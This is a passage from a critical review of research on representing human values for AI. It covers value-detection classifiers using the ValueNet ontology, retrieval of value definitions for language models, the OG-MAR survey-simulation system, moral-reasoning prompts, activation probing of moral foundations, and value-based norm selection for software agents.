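Each generated sentence was labelled according to the prompt that produced it, not by someone reading it. A sentence counts as Harm if its prompt contained examples of Harm, even if it describes no harm. An accuracy of .62 means that LightGBM correctly identified which of ten sets of prompts a sentence came from 62% of the time. This measures value detection only to the extent that Mistral-7B picked up the intended value from three examples.

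The only check on the labels was a program that rates the emotional tone of text. The sentences for Fairness and Loyalty were positive on average, and those for Oppression and Cheating were more negative. This suggests that the model often distinguished virtues from violations, but the check can't show whether a sentence labelled Fairness is about fairness or loyalty.

The classifiers also learned from incidental details of the generated text. In the logistic regression model, "john" was among the ten most heavily weighted features for Authority, Cheating and Degradation, and "emma" and "samantha" were among those for Harm. The invented place name "eldoria" counted towards Fairness. Such names help identify which prompt produced a sentence, but they would be useless or harmful on real text. Lazzari and colleagues recognise that the names come from the way they generated the sentences, and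 suggest removing the names.

These accidents also affect the comparison with sBERT. Lazzari and colleagues interpret its weak results as evidence that a difficult task benefits from a formal theory. But sBERT is designed to represent a sentence's meaning, so it may preserve less of the detail that reveals the prompt. Lazzari and colleagues also didn't train a language model on the sentences themselves, so the experiment doesn't compare sandra with the strongest kind of classifier available at the time.

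A larger problem is that sandra's scores came from the roles Mistral-7B wrote beside each sentence, while the text features came only from the sentence. The requested roles were random, so they could not reveal the value. But Mistral-7B also added roles of its own, and the three examples in the prompt showed it which roles to imitate. If the examples for Cheating contained a Perpetrator, a new sentence from that prompt was more likely to contain one too. No classifier received the role labels without ValueNet's grouping of them into values, so the improvement could come from the labels alone.

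The experiment is also partly circular, because the roles come from ValueNet, the examples were chosen to illustrate its values, and the scores measure how well the sentences fit it. Lazzari and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's biases affect their results and that the sentences may not represent how people express values. They leave tests on human-labelled data to future work.

### The value hierarchy and human labels

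Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, used human labels to test a different way of adding a theory to a classifier. They reused the news and manifesto sentences from their other study of Schwartz's nineteen values. They used the labels to derive eight broader categories: the four quadrants, the two focuses and the two attitudes. ValueNet's axioms are about the same categories.

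They trained one model to detect the categories and another to detect the values, then used the category model as a gate. If the category model didn't find conservation in a sentence, for example, the program removed any label for a value in that category, such as tradition. The remaining labels always fit the hierarchy, but the gate can only remove labels. Suppose the value model correctly labels 60 of 100 sentences about tradition. If the gate wrongly removes a quarter of those labels, only 45 remain. The gate helps only if it removes enough false labels to make up for this loss.

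It usually didn't. The table compares the best gated model with the best single ungated one, by macro-F1 over the values in each category:

| Category | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | .286 | .271 |
| Self-protection | .321 | .306 |
| Personal focus | .305 | .287 |
| Social focus | .330 | .326 |
| Openness to change | .240 | .235 |
| Conservation | .301 | .297 |
| Self-enhancement | .338 | .320 |
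| Self-transcendence | .302 | .307 |

The ungated model was significantly better for growth, self-protection, personal focus and self-enhancement. The other differences were at most .005. Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once, so they treat small differences with caution.

Part of the trouble is that the categories are hard to detect. The best model had an F1 of .50 for conservation and .34 for openness to change, so a gate built on these predictions makes many mistakes before the value model has any effect.

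Another gate first decides whether a sentence expresses any value. On the validation sentences that passed the gate, the average F1 for growth and self-protection was .77, compared with .58 for the ungated model on all validation sentences. This kind of comparison can easily make a gated design look better than it is. Here, the gate had removed many sentences without values, which left an easier problem. On the full test set, both designs scored .58.

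Yeste and Rosso conclude that the hierarchy would work better as a gentle influence on the probabilities than as a strict filter, but they didn't test this. Sandra's scores have this kind of gentle influence, because a classifier can give them little weight or ignore them. The closest comparison on human labels comes from Yeste and Rosso's other study, where giving DeBERTa word lists, including lexicons for Schwartz's values and the moral foundations, produced no reliable improvement.

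Word lists are not an ontology and contain no roles. Still, the contrast with LightGBM's gain of .17 is large, and differences between the classifiers may explain some of it. A classifier that starts from word counts has no information about what the words mean, so almost any outside knowledge could help it. DeBERTa has already learned much about word meanings from its training text, which leaves less for an outside resource to add.

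### Do the explanations give the real reasons?

Lazzari and colleagues argue that sandra makes value detection explainable as well as more accurate. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced a label, whether or not it sounds convincing. In the simple case, a faithful explanation of sandra's own scores is just a list of the roles that a sentence fills.

A neural network assigns the roles and gives no reasons for them. The experiment used Mistral-7B, and the online demonstration uses a version of the language model BART. If the network mislabels a rescuer as a Perpetrator, the list of roles will still accurately explain the score, but the score will be based on that mistake.

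The classifier then turns the scores into a label. Logistic regression is fairly easy to follow, because it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. But the weights it learns can be hard to accept. The most heavily weighted feature for Subversion was the score for Care, followed by the word "heart". Authority was the only value whose own score was among its ten most heavily weighted features. Saying that a text counts as subversive because it resembles care would accurately describe how the model works, but Moral Foundations Theory doesn't support that connection.

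LightGBM is harder to follow. Lazzari and colleagues say such models usually contain tens of thousands of trees, too many for anyone to realistically examine each one. In their chart of overall feature importance, the Authority score is about ten times as important as the scores for Oppression and Fairness. The chart doesn't show whether a high Authority score made a particular label more or less likely, or whether the score mattered for a given sentence.

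The online demonstration shows each value's score as a bar but doesn't include the trained classifier. If a later version showed those bars beside a LightGBM label, the tallest bar often wouldn't be the reason for the label, though users would naturally assume it was. One way to check would be to remove a role from a sentence, recalculate the scores and see whether the label changes. Lazzari and colleagues report no such test.

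On the generated sentences, models that people can read were less accurate. Using both the words and sandra's scores, logistic regression reached .53 and a single decision tree .42, while LightGBM reached .62. Lazzari and colleagues hope that a better ontology would let a single readable tree match the more complex models.

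## Do language models benefit from structured value knowledge?

A classifier could use ValueNet only after sandra had turned it into numbers, but a developer can put a theory of values into a language model's prompt in plain English.

Developers have tried to help language models use structured value knowledge in three ways. Some retrieve definitions of the values that seem relevant to a text, which should help if the model is unsure what those values mean. Some retrieve statements about how one value affects another, which should help if the model is unsure how the values are connected. Others name a theory in the prompt and tell the model to use it to reason through a moral question, which should help if the model knows the theory but doesn't apply it without being asked.

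### Choosing definitions for each sentence

Published value detectors usually differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell what makes one better than another. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) varied one thing at a time: the model, the amount of surrounding text, or whether the program added passages about values. They used the news and manifesto sentences from their other studies.

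The passages come from 58 short entries in plain English that Yeste and Rosso compiled by hand. Nineteen entries define the values in Schwartz's 2012 theory, 25 explain when to use a label, and 14 describe how values differ or relate. One entry explains that societal security covers national defence and economic stability, but not one person's experience of danger. Yeste and Rosso call this material a value ontology, but it has no formal classes or axioms, so a reasoner could not use it. It does explain how to tell neighbouring values on the circle apart, which ValueNet's axioms do not.

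The program selects entries by similarity of meaning:

1. A neural network turns each entry into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The same network produces a vector for the sentence. For the trained models, this vector also covers any surrounding text they receive.
3. The program finds the two entries whose vectors are closest to that vector. It uses no keywords and has no access to the correct labels.
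4. It puts the two entries into the model's input along with the sentence, and the model decides which of the nineteen values apply.

For a sentence about the duties of a national defence force, the program retrieved the definitions of societal security, which was the correct label, and personal security, the closest alternative. Overall, the retrieved entries matched the annotators' labels 41% of the time, compared with 19% for entries picked at random.

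Yeste and Rosso trained two sizes of DeBERTa on labelled sentences and tested three chatbot-style models without training them on the task. The prompts for the chatbot-style models already included one-line definitions of all nineteen values, so retrieval could help these models only by adding detail or drawing attention to particular values. The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | Parameters | Sentence | Sentence + retrieval | Document | Document + retrieval |
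|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 184 million | .260 | .273 | .285 | .314 |
| DeBERTa large | 435 million | .242 | .258 | .280 | .294 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | .198 | .219 | .181 | .202 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | .215 | .241 | .171 | .194 |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | .208 | .236 | .202 | .220 |

Retrieval raised every score, by .013 to .030. The gain for DeBERTa large with full documents is the least certain, because it was significant in only one of three training runs.

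Longer context improved scores less reliably. Including the whole document raised the scores of the two DeBERTa models by .025 and .038 but lowered those of the other three. Including only two sentences on either side lowered DeBERTa large's score from .242 to .207.

Larger models weren't reliably better either. DeBERTa large did worse than DeBERTa base in every condition. Mistral has ten times as many parameters as Gemma but scored only .010 higher on single sentences, while retrieval raised Gemma's score by .021. With retrieval, Gemma did better on them than either of the larger untrained models did without it. These three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size. They also date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't show how much retrieval would help the strongest models of 2026.

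### Relevant entries and random ones

Retrieval could help because the entries are relevant to the sentence, or because any text about values makes the model focus more on values. To find out which, Yeste and Rosso replaced the two retrieved entries with two picked at random from the same 58.

Relevant entries helped Gemma more than random ones. Random entries raised its score by .008 on single sentences and made no measurable difference when it had more context. With retrieved entries, it scored .013 to .024 higher than with random ones. Gemma already had a definition of every value, so this suggests that it benefited from having the relevant ones singled out.

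When Yeste and Rosso retrained DeBERTa base with the random entries, its score on full documents rose from .285 to .311. Choosing relevant entries raised it only to .314, a difference that could be due to chance. They explain that the same 58 entries recur throughout the training data, so the model can learn what the labels mean whichever entries accompany a sentence. That is plausible, but the control always used text about values. It therefore doesn't rule out that unrelated text would help as much, for example by making the model less likely to memorise its training sentences.

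The average gain is also the net result of many corrections and many new mistakes. Retrieval changed DeBERTa base's set of labels for 46.5% of sentences. Of these changed sets, 23% became exactly right and 20% stopped being exactly right, a net improvement for about 1.4% of all sentences.

Two sentences from one document illustrate both effects. In the first, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to maintain its living standards. DeBERTa initially labelled this as benevolence, but with the full document and two entries about societal security, it correctly chose societal security. In the second, a commissioner admits that the authorities must handle irregular arrivals better. The model had correctly labelled this as obedience to rules, but after retrieval it wrongly added societal security. An entry about a value makes the model more likely to choose that value, even for a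 sentence that only shares the topic.

The study's best score, .314, is no higher than the .315 DeBERTa reached on the same test sentences in the earlier single-sentence study, which used neither documents nor retrieval. The two studies trained the model differently and used different thresholds. Retrieval has a real effect within the matched comparisons, but it is about as small as the effect of ordinary training choices.

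Selecting relevant values may also help a model write answers for a particular person. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compared prompts containing a user's full value profile with prompts containing only the values most relevant to the question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rank correlation between the answers and the user's profile was .214 with the full profile and .354 with only the relevant values. With only the user's demographic details, it was .067, almost the same as with no information about the user.

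### Relations between values

*Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes OG-MAR, a system that predicts how a person with a given background would answer a survey question. It is meant to counter the tendency of language models to give answers typical of the Western societies that dominate their training data. The system supplies relations between values, such as how religious exclusivism might affect someone's tolerance of other groups, which a definition of religious exclusivism doesn't explain.

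The ontology's 76 classes are 12 broad topics from the World Values Survey and 64 narrower categories. Researchers fixed these classes in advance, then used competency questions to find relations between them. The questions serve as prompts rather than tests, and each asks how the categories under one topic, such as economic values, influence those under another, such as political culture.

A language model, o4-mini, answered each question after receiving survey responses from one person at a time. Seo and colleagues drew on 120 respondents, twenty from each of six world regions. Two groups of reviewers, with seven people between them, then selected relations independently, compared their choices and kept those they agreed on. The result was 150 relations, including:

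- Religious exclusivism severely undermines outgroup tolerance.
- Generalized trust fundamentally underpins outgroup tolerance.
- National identity may boost voting behavior.
- Immigration effects perception significantly reduces generalized trust.

These are claims about cause and effect in society, whereas the oppositions in ValueNet are mostly about what the values mean or whether people can pursue them together. Some of the claims are also unclear. "Immigration effects perception" covers both the view that immigration is good for a country and the view that it is bad, and it is hard to see why both would reduce trust. The frame Candidness caused the same kind of problem in ValueNet.

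The instructions to o4-mini required valid OWL but ruled out restrictions, new classes and most other features that a reasoner could use. In a simplified form, the first relation in the list would look like this:

```
ObjectProperty: undermine
  Domain: ReligiousExclusivism
  Range:  OutgroupTolerance
  Label:  "Religious Exclusivism severely undermines Outgroup Tolerance"
```

In OWL, the domain line means that anything that undermines something is a case of religious exclusivism. If someone used this relation to record that rust undermines a bridge, a reasoner would infer that the rust is religious exclusivism and the bridge is tolerance. The claim that exclusivism reduces tolerance appears only in the label, which a reasoner ignores. OG-MAR does not need a reasoner because it passes the relations to a language model as English sentences, so in practice its ontology is closer to Yeste and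 Rosso's 58 entries than to ValueNet.

### From relations to an answer

OG-MAR answers a question by combining the relations with profiles of respondents to the World Values Survey, which covers 94,728 people in 64 countries. A language model has already summarised each respondent's answers by category.

1. A classifier identifies the topic of the question, and a similarity search picks the three most relevant categories.
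2. The program retrieves relations that involve those categories, typically between three and nine.
3. It finds the five survey respondents whose demographic details best match those of the target person.
4. For each respondent, a language model plays that person. It receives the relations, the respondent's details and the relevant parts of their value profile, then chooses an answer and explains it.
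5. Another prompt asks the model to act as a judge, compare the five explanations and give a final answer. It considers the number of votes only when the explanations are about equally strong.

The first step is a weak point. The classifier identified the right topic for 96% of validation questions from the World Values Survey, but for only 34% to 54% of questions in the test surveys. The right topic was among its top three choices for 67% to 80% of the test questions.

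In one example, the target is a 48-year-old European man, and the question is whether he would object to having Jewish neighbours. The five matched respondents are two men in the Netherlands, a woman in the United States, and men in Peru and Tajikistan. One of the relations is that national identity tends to reduce tolerance of other groups. The simulated woman cites this relation and objects to Jewish neighbours, while the other four do not object. But the simulated man from Tajikistan also cites it, saying that his strong national identity reduces his tolerance, and then chooses the tolerant answer. A reader can see which relation the model used, but the relation doesn't explain why one persona objected and the other didn't.

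### Testing OG-MAR on six surveys

Seo and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 people from surveys in Europe, the United States, China, India, Africa and Latin America. They converted answers on a scale to "agree" or "disagree", so guessing would be right about half the time on those questions. They compared OG-MAR with five other methods:

- asking the model directly;
- telling it to play someone from the relevant culture;
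- taking a majority vote over several of its answers;
- having several models debate;
- ValuesRAG, an earlier system that retrieves survey evidence about values but has no relations between them.

On average, ValuesRAG was the strongest of the five with every model. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six surveys. It also includes a simplified version of OG-MAR, in which a single judge receives the same profiles and relations but no respondents are simulated.

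| Model | Asked directly | ValuesRAG | Single judge | Full OG-MAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .564 | .596 | .599 | .601 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .560 | .573 | .602 | .631 |
| Qwen 2.5 | .499 | .534 | .531 | .571 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | .474 | .563 | .563 | .632 |

OG-MAR had the best average with all four models, though its lead with GPT-4o mini was only .005. Results for individual surveys were less consistent. In India, Qwen scored .722 when asked directly and .660 with OG-MAR.

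The averages also give every survey equal weight, although 104 of the final questions come from the European survey and only three from the Latin American one. Those three questions account for roughly 30% of OG-MAR's lead over ValuesRAG with Gemini, Qwen and EXAONE.

It is harder to tell how much the ontology contributed. Comparing the single judge with ValuesRAG gives a rough idea, since both use survey profiles but only the judge has the ontology's relations. The judge scored .029 higher with Gemini and about the same with the other three models. Most of the lead with Qwen and EXAONE appeared only when the system simulated the respondents. The relations might still help the simulated respondents, but this can't be checked because no version of the system simulates respondents without the relations.

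The other ablations, which change or remove one part of the system, don't settle this. Seo and colleagues found that five respondents worked better than one, three or ten. They also varied the number of relations from one to nine, and three generally worked well, while one tended to do worse. The lower score could come from having less information about each person rather than fewer relations, because the program includes only the parts of a respondent's profile that the retrieved relations mention. A cleaner test would keep the profiles the same and remove the relations, or replace them with random ones, as Yeste and Rosso did with their entries.

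Nine experts rated the relevance of the relations OG-MAR retrieved at 3.64 out of 5 on average. This is reasonable evidence that OG-MAR finds relations on the right subject, but it doesn't show that they are true of the target person or that they improve the prediction. OG-MAR also uses more text per question than any other method, so it is the most expensive to run.

### Telling a model to reason with a theory

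The third approach uses prompts without retrieval. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) prompted models to make moral judgements using a named theory of values and a named ethical theory. If the question is whether to report a friend's tax fraud, such a prompt might lead the model to consider benevolence towards the friend, obedience to rules, and the needs of each person involved.

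The experiments covered 12 open models, with 3 billion to 123 billion parameters, and four sets of moral questions: Value Kaleidoscope, UniMoral, MoralCoT and the deontology part of ETHICS. Each question offers two answers, and accuracy is the share of a model's answers that match the dataset's. The simplest prompt requests only an answer. Another includes an instruction to reason first but doesn't mention any theory.

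To choose a theory, Chakraborty and colleagues combined four value systems, including Schwartz's and Moral Foundations Theory, with eight ethical theories and tested the combinations on two of the models. Schwartz's values combined with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and duties within relationships, had the highest average accuracy, at 62.7%. Moral Foundations Theory combined with deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, reached 62.3%. This ranking gives little reason to prefer Schwartz's theory, because the averages are close and results varied by several points across datasets and models.

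They chose a reasoning strategy in the same way from six that mention no theory of values. The best was "first principles", which asks the model to derive its judgement from basic premises and definitions. They then ran the selected prompts on all 12 models and used a regression to estimate the average gain over asking for an answer alone, allowing for differences between models and datasets:

| Prompt | Gain in accuracy, percentage points |
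|---|---|
| Reason first, with no theory | 3.6 |
| Reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7 |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3 |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that prompts with an explicit moral structure improve accuracy, and all three gains are statistically significant. But to test whether a value theory helps, the Schwartz prompt should be compared with the prompt that only asks the model to reason, and their accuracy differs by 0.1 points. Nearly all the benefit of the Schwartz prompt seems to come from getting the model to reason at all. The first-principles prompt, which names no values, improved accuracy by twice as much as the Schwartz prompt.

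Even the 0.1 points may be an overestimate, because the winning combination was chosen using the same four datasets and two of the same models that were used to estimate the gains. This favours combinations that happened to do well there. The result for first principles has the same problem, though its lead is much larger. Every prompt with a value system also included an ethical theory, so the experiment can't show what the values contributed alone.

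The study also trained a model with 3 billion parameters to imitate explanations written by two much larger models. This improved its accuracy, and the gain was again largest when the explanations used first principles.

### Do models already have this knowledge?

Training on a large part of the internet exposes a model to a great deal of writing about care, loyalty and fairness, including psychologists' descriptions of them. The model may therefore already represent the distinctions between Schwartz's values, which would explain why naming them in a prompt adds so little. Researchers have looked for such representations in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text.

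In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each of the five original moral foundations, such as violations of care or loyalty. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activations on its scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios. This gave a direction in activation space, and a text's position along it measures how strongly the model associates the text with that foundation.

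They then tested the directions on human-labelled posts from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which De Giorgis used for ValueNet. All five directions picked out the right posts better than chance in all seven models that had been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. In the weakest cases, a direction might rank a relevant post above a comparison post little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

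To test whether models use these directions, Yu and colleagues added each one to the activations while the model answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, this increased the model's agreement with that foundation in proportion to the amount added. It also shifted answers to questions about Schwartz's values and politics in ways that psychologists would expect. This is good evidence that the distinctions affect what models write, and that models can learn them from ordinary text alone.

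A language model could represent individual values without representing how they relate. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared the directions that represent six moral foundations, including liberty, in three smaller models. He trained a simple classifier for each foundation on 32 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, then measured the cosine of the angles between the resulting directions. A cosine of 1 means that two foundations share a direction, and a cosine of 0 means that their directions are unrelated.

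The average cosine between the foundations was .26, compared with .013 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and formality, so the foundations were distinct but had something in common. The overlap may come from morality, but it could also come from emotion, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson calls this an open question.

Moral Foundations Theory also classes care, fairness and liberty as "individualising" foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" foundations, because they hold groups together. If models had absorbed this distinction, the directions for foundations in the same category should be more alike than those for foundations in different categories. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different categories.

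However, the test could not have produced a significant result. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the theory's division would fit best by chance one time in ten, and the usual standard is one in twenty. The theory's division never ranked above fourth, so nothing suggests that a stronger test would have found the groups, but six directions in small models are too few to rule them out.

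These studies are evidence against giving definitions of the foundations to models that already distinguish them. Relations between the foundations may be more useful to supply, since a model could represent each foundation clearly and still not organise them as the theory does. In prompting experiments so far, however, selected definitions gave a small but repeatable gain, while the contribution of OG-MAR's relations remains unclear.

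One explanation is that Yeste and Rosso's entries contain more than general knowledge of values. For example, the annotators counted economic stability as societal security, which a model couldn't infer from general knowledge of values alone. The 25 entries on when to use a label describe conventions of this kind. The main comparisons treat all 58 entries as one source, so they can't show whether the gain came from the theory or from the conventions.

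### Keeping values outside the model

In *Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (Why, What, and How)* (2024), Sheth and Roy argue for storing values explicitly in knowledge graphs and connecting these to neural networks. Their main concern is that a model could represent every value accurately and still give its users no way to inspect or change how it uses them.

In their view, a society's values need a representation that is unambiguous, so that everyone interprets a value in the same way, dynamic, because values change, and open to rational scrutiny, like a constitution that anyone can read. They believe knowledge graphs can meet all three requirements, because the builders of a knowledge graph have to agree on definitions, have methods for revising them, and can use reasoners whose logical properties are well understood.

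They also distinguish values that experts have deliberated over from the preferences of many people, which may include widespread biases. A model trained to give answers that people prefer could absorb those biases, and nobody could find them by reading its parameters.

The proposed system has a fast part and a slow part, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of human thinking. Neural networks make routine decisions by recognising patterns, and a knowledge graph supports slower reasoning about values and laws. A new notation, part logic and part vectors, would let the two exchange information, and another component would determine when a situation needs slow reasoning. In a car, for instance, the network would handle ordinary driving, and the graph would be used if a cyclist suddenly entered the lane and the car had to either hit the bicycle or swerve into oncoming traffic.

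Sheth and Roy cite as evidence that knowledge graphs work well in search and recommendation, that logicians have proved useful results about reasoners, and that researchers have made progress on each component separately. They offer no experiment and describe a complete system as "still a work in progress".

The success of search engines is weak support, because facts about places or products are much easier to agree on than values. The logical results guarantee that conclusions follow from the axioms, but the axioms can still be wrong, as ValueNet's treatment of patriotism shows. Sheth and Roy mention two principles that could settle cases like the driving example, minimising deaths and respecting each person's right not to be deliberately harmed. A graph can define both unambiguously, but someone still has to decide which takes priority.

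The argument about control is stronger, because a person can read and edit a graph far more easily than a model's parameters. But editing the graph gives people control only if the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In OG-MAR, a persona could cite a relation and then choose an answer that the relation counts against. Researchers could test how closely the answers follow the graph by reversing that relation, so that national identity increases tolerance, and running the same questions again.

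## Can software agents make decisions with a value ontology?

In OG-MAR, a language model determines what a relation between two values means for a particular answer, and nobody can check how. Researchers who design software agents, programs that choose their own actions, have tried to specify this step explicitly. They need more than a list of values, because a list that includes fairness doesn't specify which of two actions is fairer.

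### From a label to an action

Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* that earlier designs for moral agents often used values as labels that programmers attached to actions or other options. Such an agent can avoid an action labelled "unfair", but it can't judge one that nobody has labelled. They propose giving the agent a goal that stands in for the value in a particular context. For gender equality, the goal might be equal pay for equal work in the workplace and an even division of chores at home.

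An agent often meets such a goal only partly, so Montes and colleagues give each goal a degree of satisfaction. For economic equality, the agent could measure this with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. The more weight an agent gives to equality, the lower the index at which it would act.

The agent also has to predict the results of its actions. *Value Alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) uses values to compare states of the world and to decide which of two actions is better. An action's results often depend on other agents, whose behaviour depends partly on norms. In this field, a norm is a rule that makes some actions more likely than others, usually through rewards and punishments.

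To make decisions based on fairness, an agent needs a context, something to measure, possible outcomes and the norms that apply. De Giorgis and colleagues built ValueNet to find values in text, so it covers little of this.

### The VAE ontology

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology for Value Awareness Engineering*, present the VAE ontology as a common vocabulary for agents that reason about values. Researchers in this field had been using words such as "norm" and "alignment" in incompatible ways. The ontology takes most of its main classes from existing resources:

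| Class | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A person or program that acts | DOLCE |
| Norm | A rule for agents | DOLCE, with terms from ODRL |
| Outcome | An event that happens or that someone brings about | DOLCE |
| Value | An abstract concept, such as security | ValueNet, including its Schwartz values |
| Statement | A claim, such as that a norm promotes a value | DOLCE's Description |
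| Context | The setting in which a claim applies | DOLCE's Situation |

ODRL is a standard for stating what people may do with content and services, and it has classes for things like permissions.

The class of statements matters most for decisions. It lets the ontology record that an agent considers a norm fair in a particular context and because of certain properties, without recording as a fact that the norm is fair. Two agents can therefore disagree about a norm without causing a contradiction. However, a reasoner can't infer "this norm is fair" from "Anna states that this norm is fair", so someone has to decide whose statements an agent should act on.

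Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues wrote seven competency questions for the ontology. Three cover what there is to reason about: how a context or theory defines a value-related concept, how norms affect agents, and which outcomes exist and who takes part in them. Two cover the link to values: which properties of an outcome or norm relate to a given value in a given context, and what an agent can state about alignment based on those properties. The other two cover which agents someone has stated to be value-aware, judging by their behaviour, and what arguments an agent gives for its statements.

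A program could answer all seven questions and still have no way to choose between two actions, because none of them is about what an agent should do. So far, the ontology can also only represent arguments, and its developers left a working argumentation system to future work.

### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents each value as a taxonomy, with a general concept at the top, narrower concepts below it and properties that a program can measure at the bottom. A concept can have more than one parent. For instance, equal treatment belongs under both social justice and equality.

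Their main example is fairness in uHelp, an app for finding help within one's social network, such as someone who can lend chairs for a party:

```
fairness
  reciprocity
    balanced give and take
      p1: requests in proportion to offers of help
      p2: requests in proportion to help actually given
  fair treatment
    balanced division of labour
      p3: tasks spread evenly over volunteers
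    fair reward (no property yet)
```

*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer account of the same framework, describes how this taxonomy grew. A community of single parents in Barcelona wanted to stop members from constantly asking for help and never offering any, so they understood fairness as balanced give and take. That didn't suit a community of volunteers who supported older people, since nobody expected the older people to help in return. This community wanted to share the work evenly among the volunteers, so the taxonomy gained a new branch.

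The properties may also need revision. Osman and d'Inverno imagine that the app starts with p2, which counts only how often a member is chosen to help. Members who volunteer but are never chosen would then lose the right to ask for help. Adding p1, which counts offers to help, solves this.

Each community rates the importance of the properties on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1 (most important):

| Property | Single parents, after revising their view | Community supporting older people |
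|---|---|---|
| p1: requests match offers | 0.8 | 0 |
| p2: requests match help given | 0 | 0 |
| p3: tasks spread evenly | 0.7 | 0.9 |

A concept's importance is the average importance of the items directly below it. Osman and d'Inverno say that in the second community, the concepts above p3 inherit its importance of 0.9. But if a program averages over the whole taxonomy, as their algorithm does, reciprocity gets 0 and fair treatment gets 0.9, so fairness gets only 0.45. The community would appear to care half as much about fairness because it has a single clear idea of it. Removing the irrelevant reciprocity branch before averaging would avoid this.

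### Scoring behaviour and choosing between norms

To score a group's behaviour, a program multiplies the importance of each relevant property by the degree to which the group satisfies it, then divides the total by the number of properties. Osman and d'Inverno give an example in which p1 has an importance of 1 and p3 an importance of 0.5. The group satisfies p1 to a degree of 0.5 and p3 to a degree of 0.9:

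```
alignment = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475
```

A group that satisfied both properties perfectly would score only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties instead of by their total importance. Scores from communities with different ratings are therefore hard to compare, but the formula can still rank options within one community.

Suppose this group considers a new norm under which members can ask for help only after offering some. A simulation predicts that satisfaction of p1 would rise to 0.9 and satisfaction of p3 would fall to 0.4, because a few keen members would take most of the tasks. The score would be (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, so a program that maximises alignment would adopt the norm. The community supporting older people counts only p3, with an importance of 0.9. With the same predictions, its score would fall from 0.81 to 0.36, and the program would reject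 the norm.

These choices are good only if the formulas for the properties are right. In both papers, the formula for p1 requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises as this ratio rises. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it once would therefore count as fairer than one who does the reverse, although the single parents wanted to prevent the first kind of behaviour. The ratio is presumably inverted. A reasoner would not detect the mistake, because the formula doesn't contradict anything else in the ontology.

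Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent such a taxonomy as a set of statements. Every concept and property in it is a claim by some agent, and the taxonomy as a whole has a context. In ValueNet, by contrast, the statement that societal security is a kind of security holds for every agent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also use SWRL, a language for if-then rules with variables. Some of their rules prevent loops in the taxonomy, so that fairness, for example, can't be a subtype of one of its own subtypes.

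### Judging norms by their results

The VAE ontology also represents two earlier methods for choosing norms. One, from *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022), evaluates norms by what happens when agents are subject to them. The norms have adjustable parameters, and a program searches for the settings whose results best fit a set of values.

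Suppose two people have wealth of 80 and 20, and a norm taxes both at the same rate and divides the money equally between them. The rate is the norm's parameter. The Gini index is 0.30 with no tax, 0.27 with a tax of 10% and 0.15 with a tax of 50%. If equality is the only value and the tax doesn't affect behaviour, the best rate is 100%. In a more realistic model, people might work less as the tax rises, so a program would have to simulate many possible histories and average the results.

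Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues added classes for norms with parameters, for sets of norms, and for functions that measure how well a state of the world fits a value. They define alignment as a property measured over the set of paths that the norms allow. The ontology can therefore record that a rate of 50% scored best and which paths the score covers, but the search and simulations run outside the ontology.

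### Judging norms by the values they support

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) links norms to values directly. In its model, each norm promotes or demotes certain values to some degree, regardless of what happens when people follow it. The task is to choose the set of norms that best supports the values, while considering what the norms cost to implement.

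A simplified example is a park with a budget of 5 and three possible norms:

| Norm | Support for values | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban dogs | 4 | 1 |
| Allow dogs on leads | 5 | 2 |
| Close the gates at ten | 3 | 3 |

The two norms about dogs have the highest combined support of any affordable set, at 9, but they contradict each other. The best remaining choice is to allow dogs on leads and close the gates, which has a support of 8 and uses the whole budget.

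Norms in this model can exclude or substitute for each other, and one norm can be a more general version of another. A set of norms is sound if none of them conflict and none are redundant. For example, a ban on all animals would make a ban on dogs redundant. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues represent all these relations, along with costs, budgets and the order of importance among values. A separate program has to find the best set by solving a linear optimisation problem.

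The ontology doesn't specify where the numbers for support come from. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* says that functions assigning such numbers are common in the field but that researchers typically neglect to define them mathematically. Someone who disagrees that a ban on dogs deserves a 4 has no measurement to check, whereas the taxonomy for fairness at least breaks it down into numbers of requests and offers.

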